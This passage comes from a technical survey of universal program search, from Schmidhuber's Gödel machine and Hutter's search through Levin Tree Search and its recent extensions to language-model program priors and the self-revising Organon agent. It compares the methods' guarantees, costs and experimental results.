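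Proofs also extend the method to tasks that Levin search and OOPS cannot handle. If the goal is to collect as much reward as possible over a lifetime, fully testing one strategy takes the whole lifetime and leaves no time to test another. A proof about the strategy may be much shorter than the test.

SSA needs only a clock and a running total of rewards, whereas the Gödel machine needs a correct formal description of itself and its world. It must also ignore any change it cannot prove to be an improvement, and Gödel's theorem implies that some true statements have no proof within a given set of axioms. This does not worry Schmidhuber, because he thinks humans could not do much with an unprovable improvement either. But engineers regularly adopt changes because they worked in tests, as SSA does.

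The time needed to find a proof is a more serious problem. The initial proof searcher uses a form of Levin search over programs that write proofs, so it starts with Levin search's constant factor. Schmidhuber answers that the machine can rewrite the searcher to make it faster. But to do so, it must first find a proof with the slow searcher. *Gödel Machines* contains no experiments, so it offers no evidence of how long this would take.

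### Generality against speed

In *The New AI* (2003), Schmidhuber presented program search as a route to general intelligence. He argued that most AI systems of the previous 50 years were very limited, based on heuristics, or both, and that theory now offered general and provably optimal methods. A search through all programs can in principle find anything a computer can do, including better ways of searching. He outlined an agent with two copies of OOPS, one searching for programs that predict the environment and the other for actions that should do well according to those predictions.

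The main objection is the size of the constants, and a search method published by Hutter in 2002 shows how hard they are to get rid of. It applies to any well-defined problem, even if answers are slow to check, and runs three processes side by side:

1. One spends 10% of the time going through all possible proofs. It collects programs that provably solve the problem, each with a provable limit on its running time.
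2. Another spends 10% of the time calculating these limits for the input at hand.
3. The third spends 80% of the time running the program with the lowest limit found so far.

If some program *p* provably solves the problem within *t*ₚ(*x*) steps on input *x*, the whole search takes at most

5 × *t*ₚ(*x*) + *d*ₚ × (time to calculate *t*ₚ(*x*)) + *c*ₚ

steps. Levin's huge factor on the running time has shrunk to 5. The constant *d*ₚ can be very large, but it multiplies only the time for calculating the limit, which is often short. The real difficulty is *c*ₚ, which doubles with every additional bit in the length of the proof. For a proof of 1,000 bits, about as long as 125 characters of text, it exceeds 10^300 steps. Hutter himself calls the bounds on these constants "tremendous".

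Schmidhuber does not dispute this. He writes that Levin's and Hutter's searches can be seen as academic exercises, and he prefers bias-optimality because it does not ignore constants. Even so, an 8-bias-optimal search for a program of probability 2^−50 can take 8 × 2^50 times as long as running the program. Schmidhuber calculates that even a computer with the mass of the sun, running at the physical limit of speed, could barely solve a task that required 200 new bits of program and 10^20 steps of running time. It might solve such a task in a minute, but one that required 300 new bits would remain out of reach for centuries. OOPS can therefore make progress only if each task is a small step from the ones before.

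In 2010, Schaul and Schmidhuber wrote that the conflict between a general language and a fast search cannot be resolved. At one extreme is a language that can express every program, and at the other is a language whose only program is a ready-made solution. The language in their own test was close to the second extreme, since it contained two existing solvers for deciding whether logical formulas with 250 variables could be made true. One solver was fast and could start from different random seeds, but it never stopped if a formula could not be made true. The other was slower but handled both cases.

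The search divided the time between the two solvers so that it could never take more than three times as long as the better one, and it performed well on 100 formulas. The result is practical, but people had written both solvers, and the search only set how long each ran. Schaul and Schmidhuber left for future work a version that adapts its probabilities, as ALS does. The optimality theorems do not help in choosing the language or starting probabilities, and in all these experiments that choice largely determined whether the search was feasible.

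### Search in random environments

Levin search, ALS and OOPS all assume that a test shows whether a program works. In a random environment, a bad program may succeed by luck and a good one may fail. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber's *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (2011) extended universal search to such environments.

Their method puts all programs in a numbered list and works in epochs. In each epoch it runs each of the first *N* programs for *E* episodes, with at most *C* computing steps per action, and averages each program's rewards. It then uses the program with the best average for *X* more episodes. All four numbers grow without limit from epoch to epoch. *E* must grow faster than *N*, because the more programs are tested, the more likely it is that one gets the best average by luck. *X* must grow faster than *N* × *E*, so that testing takes up an ever smaller share of the episodes.

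Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the average reward then converges to the best that computable strategies can achieve. The result covers partially observable tasks with finitely many states, actions and observations, provided that episode length has a bounded mean and variance. It sets no bound on convergence time, and a 50-bit program could be about 10^15 places down the list.

They tried the method on a task with 49 states in which the agent saw only one bit at a time and each action had the opposite of its usual effect 30% of the time. To keep the search practical, they replaced general programs with tables that choose an action from the last few observations. The best table used three observations and was number 128 on the list. It entered the search in epoch 13, but the method did not pick it reliably until about epoch 20, when each table played enough episodes to distinguish good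 tables from lucky ones.

Glasmachers and Schmidhuber do not claim that the method is practical for real problems. They suggest that the most important step towards making it practical is to put programs that are likely to succeed near the front of the list. The method does not learn this order by itself, and it would start a second task with the same list as the first.

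## Search guided by learned program probabilities, 2018 to 2026

Neural networks provided a way to learn that order. A trained network can take a puzzle as input and give each possible next move a probability, whereas ALS uses a single table of probabilities for all tasks. Orseau, Lattimore and colleagues used such a network to guide a search derived from Levin's in *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018).

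### Levin Tree Search

Their method, Levin Tree Search, is for puzzles in which every move has a certain outcome. One example is Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The search builds a tree of move sequences from the starting position. Each node stands for one sequence, and expanding a node means adding every possible next move to it. A node's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. Its depth is the number of positions along the way, so the starting position has depth 1. The search always expands the node with the lowest value of

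depth / probability.

A search guided by probability alone can get stuck. Suppose one of two equally likely first moves leads into an endless corridor with only one move at each step. Every node in the corridor has probability 1/2, so a search that always picks the most probable node never tries a node with probability 1/4. Picking the node with the lowest ratio of depth to probability avoids this. A node of depth 3 and probability 1/4 scores 12, so the search tries it once the corridor nodes get past depth 6. Depth plays the role that running time plays in Levin search.

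The same ratio limits the length of the search. If a goal has depth *d* and probability *P*, the search expands at most *d*/*P* nodes before reaching it. The proof takes a few lines:

1. Let *c* be the goal's ratio *d*/*P*. Every node expanded before the goal has a ratio of at most *c*.
2. Consider the nodes at the ends of the branches explored so far. The depth of each is at most *c* times its probability.
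3. Every expanded node lies on the way to one of these end nodes, so there are at most as many expanded nodes as the depths of the end nodes add up to.
4. The probabilities of the end nodes add up to at most 1, so their depths add up to at most *c*.

Orseau and colleagues say that they based the algorithm on Levin search and adapted the theorem from Solomonoff's 1984 treatment of it. But their algorithm searches sequences of moves, which, unlike programs, contain no loops. In the large maze of 1996, four lines of code produced a path of 127 steps. Levin Tree Search must multiply 127 probabilities for a path of that length. If the network gives the right move a probability of 0.9 each time, the bound is about 83 million nodes. At 0.99 it is about 460, so the method depends heavily on how well the network has learned.

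### Training on the bound

Orseau and Lelis showed in 2021 how to train the network for this purpose. They add up *d*/*P* over all problems solved so far and adjust the network to reduce this total, which is an upper limit on the work needed to find the same solutions again.

ALS has no such objective. Its update moves each probability by a fixed fraction γ, whether the search took a thousand steps or ten million. The new objective gives most weight to the solutions hardest to find. If two solutions have ratios of 100 and 10,000, doubling the probability of the first lowers the total by 50, while doubling that of the second lowers it by 5,000. As with ALS, the learned probabilities are not guaranteed to help on new problems.

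Training usually starts with an untrained network. The search tries a large set of problems with a limit on the number of nodes, and the network learns from any solutions found. The improved network then guides another pass. If a pass solves no new problems, the limit goes up. Solving easy problems thus helps the search solve harder ones, as the nearer goals did for ALS.

Training a neural network may not find the best available parameters. Orseau, Hutter and Lelis (2023), in *Levin Tree Search with Context Models*, replaced the network with many small predictors, each of which uses only part of the situation. For example, one may use the square to the agent's left and another the agent's last move. Each predictor gives every move a probability. The method multiplies these together and rescales the results to add up to 1. In one of their examples, none of the five predictors gives any move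 a probability above 1/3. Two give all moves equal probability, but the other three each rule out a different wrong move, and the product gives the right move a probability close to 1.

The training objective for this kind of model is convex, so training cannot get stuck at a false low point, and standard methods converge to the best parameters for a given set of solutions. In tests on a sliding puzzle with 24 tiles, the neural version failed on most problems, while the new version solved every one in a fraction of a second. The new version also learned to solve Rubik's Cube by expanding a few hundred nodes, where earlier machine-learning methods needed hundreds of thousands.

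### Starting again from promising positions

Long solutions remain difficult to find because a solution's probability is the product of the probabilities of its moves. If a solution has two halves of ten moves, and each half has a probability of 1/1,000, the whole has a probability of one in a million and the bound is about 21 million nodes. A 2024 extension of Levin Tree Search in effect starts a new search at every node and divides the effort among these searches. If the searches from the beginning and the halfway point each get a tenth of the effort, the bound falls to about 100,000 nodes.

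The extension needs a rule for dividing the effort. *Structure-Induced Information for Rerooting Levin Tree Search* (Tuero, Buro and colleagues, 2026) tested two rules and a combination of them. The first groups the positions found so far into closely connected regions, such as the rooms of a building, and gives more effort to nodes in small regions, which the search has barely explored. The second gives more effort to nodes that a neural network estimates to be near the goal.

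They trained each method on thousands of problems in Sokoban and three other puzzle worlds. In BoulderDash the agent collects diamonds and keys, in CraftWorld it makes tools from raw materials, and in the travelling-salesman task it visits a set of cities on a grid. The table gives the average number of nodes each method expanded per test problem. Weighted A* is a classical search guided by estimated distance to the goal, and the subgoal method uses a network to generate intermediate targets.

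| Task | Levin Tree Search | Weighted A* | Subgoal method (PHS*) | Combined rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoulderDash | 195,451 (10 of 100 solved) | 481 | 360 | 93 |
| CraftWorld | 306,224 | 1,888 | 1,413 | 1,348 |
| Sokoban | 1,914 | 1,201 | 1,631 | 1,736 |
| Travelling salesman | 217 | 180,381 | 46 | 56 |

The combined rule came first on two tasks and close to first on the others, while plain Levin Tree Search and Weighted A* each did very badly on at least one task. Tuero and colleagues explain that methods that ran out of training time did much worse in testing, so the largest figures probably reflect poor training.

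The benefit was clearest when they filled BoulderDash levels with dirt, which doesn't affect the solution but greatly increases the number of possible positions. With 30% dirt, the subgoal method solved 11 of 10,000 training problems in 278 hours of computing time, while the combined rule solved all 10,000 in 16.5 hours. The distance rule alone was simpler and faster, solving 9,996 in 8.4 hours.

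### Speed-up as shared information

In *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, Achille and Soatto (2025) give a general limit on how much past solutions can speed up a search. They measure the difficulty of a solution by its length divided by its probability, which they note is closely related to the ratio in Levin Tree Search. The solution can be a program, a series of moves or the chain of reasoning that a language model writes before answering.

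If learning from past data *D* raises the probability of a solution *h* from *P*(*h*) to *P*(*h* | *D*), the search becomes faster by the same factor. A solution of probability *P* takes −log₂ *P* bits to describe in an ideal code, so

log₂(speed-up) = bits needed for *h* before learning − bits needed after.

The right-hand side is the information the data provide about the solution, as measured with the model in use. To find the best possible speed-up, Achille and Soatto replace the model's code with the shortest possible programs. The result is the algorithmic information that the data and the solution share.

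In the earlier ALS calculation, for example, one success with a learning rate of 0.32 made the same four-line program 160 times as probable, a gain of about 7.3 bits. With nine equally likely instructions, the four lines originally took 12.7 bits to describe, so search still has to find the other 5.4. A program that shares three of the four lines gains 4.9 bits, and one that shares none loses 2.2. The loss occurs because a particular model can learn probabilities that don't suit the next program, which the ideal measure leaves out.

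Achille and Soatto acknowledge that the theorem follows from simple algebra once difficulty is defined this way. It limits how much a method like ALS can gain but gives no method for finding the shared information.

They cite the 1997 paper on ALS, crediting it with the observation that solutions generally share no algorithmic information and with stressing that learning is valuable for saving time. They say their own solution "bears no similarity" to it. In the acknowledgements, they thank Schmidhuber for pointing out references missing from an earlier version, but do not say which ones. The citation shows that they knew of ALS, but not that it influenced their theory.

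Another theorem shows that the complexity of the process that generates the tasks limits the speed-up from training. If a 20-bit program can describe that process, training can make the search at most about 2^20, or a million, times faster. Human writing seems to have no such limit, because according to Hilberg's law, an empirical regularity, the information that two neighbouring stretches of text share keeps growing with their length. If this holds, longer solutions can gain more from training, but they also require more data.

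Achille and Soatto's estimate of how much training text is needed appears to contain a slip. They say that solutions of 10,000 tokens (words or parts of words) call for about 100,000 tokens of training text, which assumes that the requirement grows as the solution length to the power 1.25. Their own formula gives the exponent as 1/(1 − β), which is 5 when β is 0.8, the value they use. The estimate remains in the revised version they published in 2026.

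Achille and Soatto also warn that a system with no penalty for search time can succeed without learning anything, by trying every possible answer until one passes the check. If a problem takes 2^40 steps without learning, a system limited to 2^30 steps must acquire at least 10 bits of useful information, but one allowed 2^40 steps needs none. They call a system that relies on such exhaustive search a savant, and they recommend subtracting a penalty for search time from its reward. SSA's measure of reward per step has a similar effect.

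Like Levin search, the theory covers only tasks with a checker, such as writing code that must pass given tests or proving a theorem when a program can check the proof. Achille and Soatto call this restriction "admittedly narrow" and do not cover cases where the system must also learn what counts as success.

### Language models as a source of programs

A language model can replace the probability table in ALS. It assigns a probability to every program it could write, based on what it learned from a vast amount of text and code before the first task. ALS began with equal probabilities and learned only from its own successes. The basic cycle of proposing programs, testing them and reusing what worked can stay the same.

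*LLM Priors for ERM over Programs* (Singhal, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) tested the first two parts of this cycle. Each of its 13 main tasks has a hidden rule that sorts inputs into two classes, for example whether a 100-digit number is prime. A language model receives 100 labelled examples and proposes up to five Python programs. A separate procedure runs them on another 100 examples and keeps the one with the fewest errors. The procedure does not return the results to the model. The final test uses 10,000 new inputs.

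With GPT-5-Thinking, an OpenAI model from 2025, and access to tools, the method reached 100% accuracy on ten of the tasks and 96.9% on another, which involved counting cycles in a graph. Small language models trained directly on the examples mostly stayed close to the 50% expected from guessing. On three tasks that Singhal and colleagues examined more closely, even 100,000 training examples did not help much.

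The two remaining tasks show the limits of what the model learned in training. For prime numbers, the model could propose a well-known primality test. When the rule was whether the number plus 47 is prime, accuracy fell to 80.6%. On a task based on SHA-256, a cryptographic function whose output is designed to look random, accuracy was 50.1%.

Singhal and colleagues describe the model as a prior that makes good programs more probable. If each proposal is good with probability *p*, the search needs about 1/*p* proposals to find a good one, which is similar to the constant factor in Levin search. They cite Levin's 1973 paper when they discuss how much computation it takes to try every program.

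But a good prior is probably only part of the explanation. In one task, the answer depends on whether the number of ones in ten secret positions is odd. There are about 17 trillion ways to choose ten positions out of 100, and the experimenters chose them at random, so the model could not have learned them in training. GPT-5-Thinking scored 50.4% on this task without tools and 100% with them. A model that can run code can work out the positions from the examples by solving a system of equations. It may therefore have done a good deal of computation before making the first of its five proposals.

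The experiment also does not use successful programs to update the model's probabilities, so the method resembles plain Levin search with much better initial probabilities.

### An agent that revises its own search

*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a language-model agent that changes how it searches while it works. Organon keeps a collection of programs, picks some to improve, and scores the new versions with a fixed test. The agent can rewrite the rules for picking and keeping programs, its instructions to the helper models that write new versions, its memory and its diagnostic tools. It can also revise the procedures it uses to judge its own revisions.

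The agent decides how many new programs to try before it next reviews its results. At each review, it may change part of the system. After the next batch, it decides whether to keep, refine or withdraw the change. Withdrawing a change restores the previous component but preserves all programs and results collected in the meantime.

SSA also undoes changes that have not helped, but it decides by a fixed comparison of reward rates, whereas Organon's agent can look for the cause of a problem. In one run the agent found that a faulty rule was keeping the five weakest programs instead of the strongest. It corrected the rule and recovered a discarded program that became an ancestor of the eventual winner. In another run it went back from eight helpers to five after measuring that eight produced fewer programs per minute. Organon lacks SSA's guarantee that each surviving change was followed by a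 faster intake of reward, and a language model's judgement may be better or worse than SSA's test.

Ahmed and colleagues tested Organon on 21 tasks, with at most 100 new programs per task. The agent made 2 to 22 revisions per run and withdrew some on 12 of the tasks. Organon scored highest of four search systems on all ten programming-contest problems, and its average score was 20.5% above that of the runner-up, EvoX. It was also fastest on three of four tasks of speeding up code for graphics processors, but best on only one of three mathematical tasks.

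These results do not show how much self-revision contributed. On 14 of the 21 tasks, at least 70% of the improvement came after the first revision. But the first revision typically came after only four programs, so most of the improvement would probably have come after that point anyway. EvoX also revises parts of its search, and the two systems differ in other ways. Ahmed and colleagues say that future work should test revisions individually. Schmidhuber's 1997 work on incremental self-improvement left the same question open.

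Organon's resemblance to that work is not evidence that it was derived from it. Ahmed and colleagues place their system among language-model methods for evolving programs and recent self-modifying agents, and their survey of related work mentions neither ALS nor SSA. Organon also does not yet carry what it has learned from one task to the next, which was the purpose of ALS.
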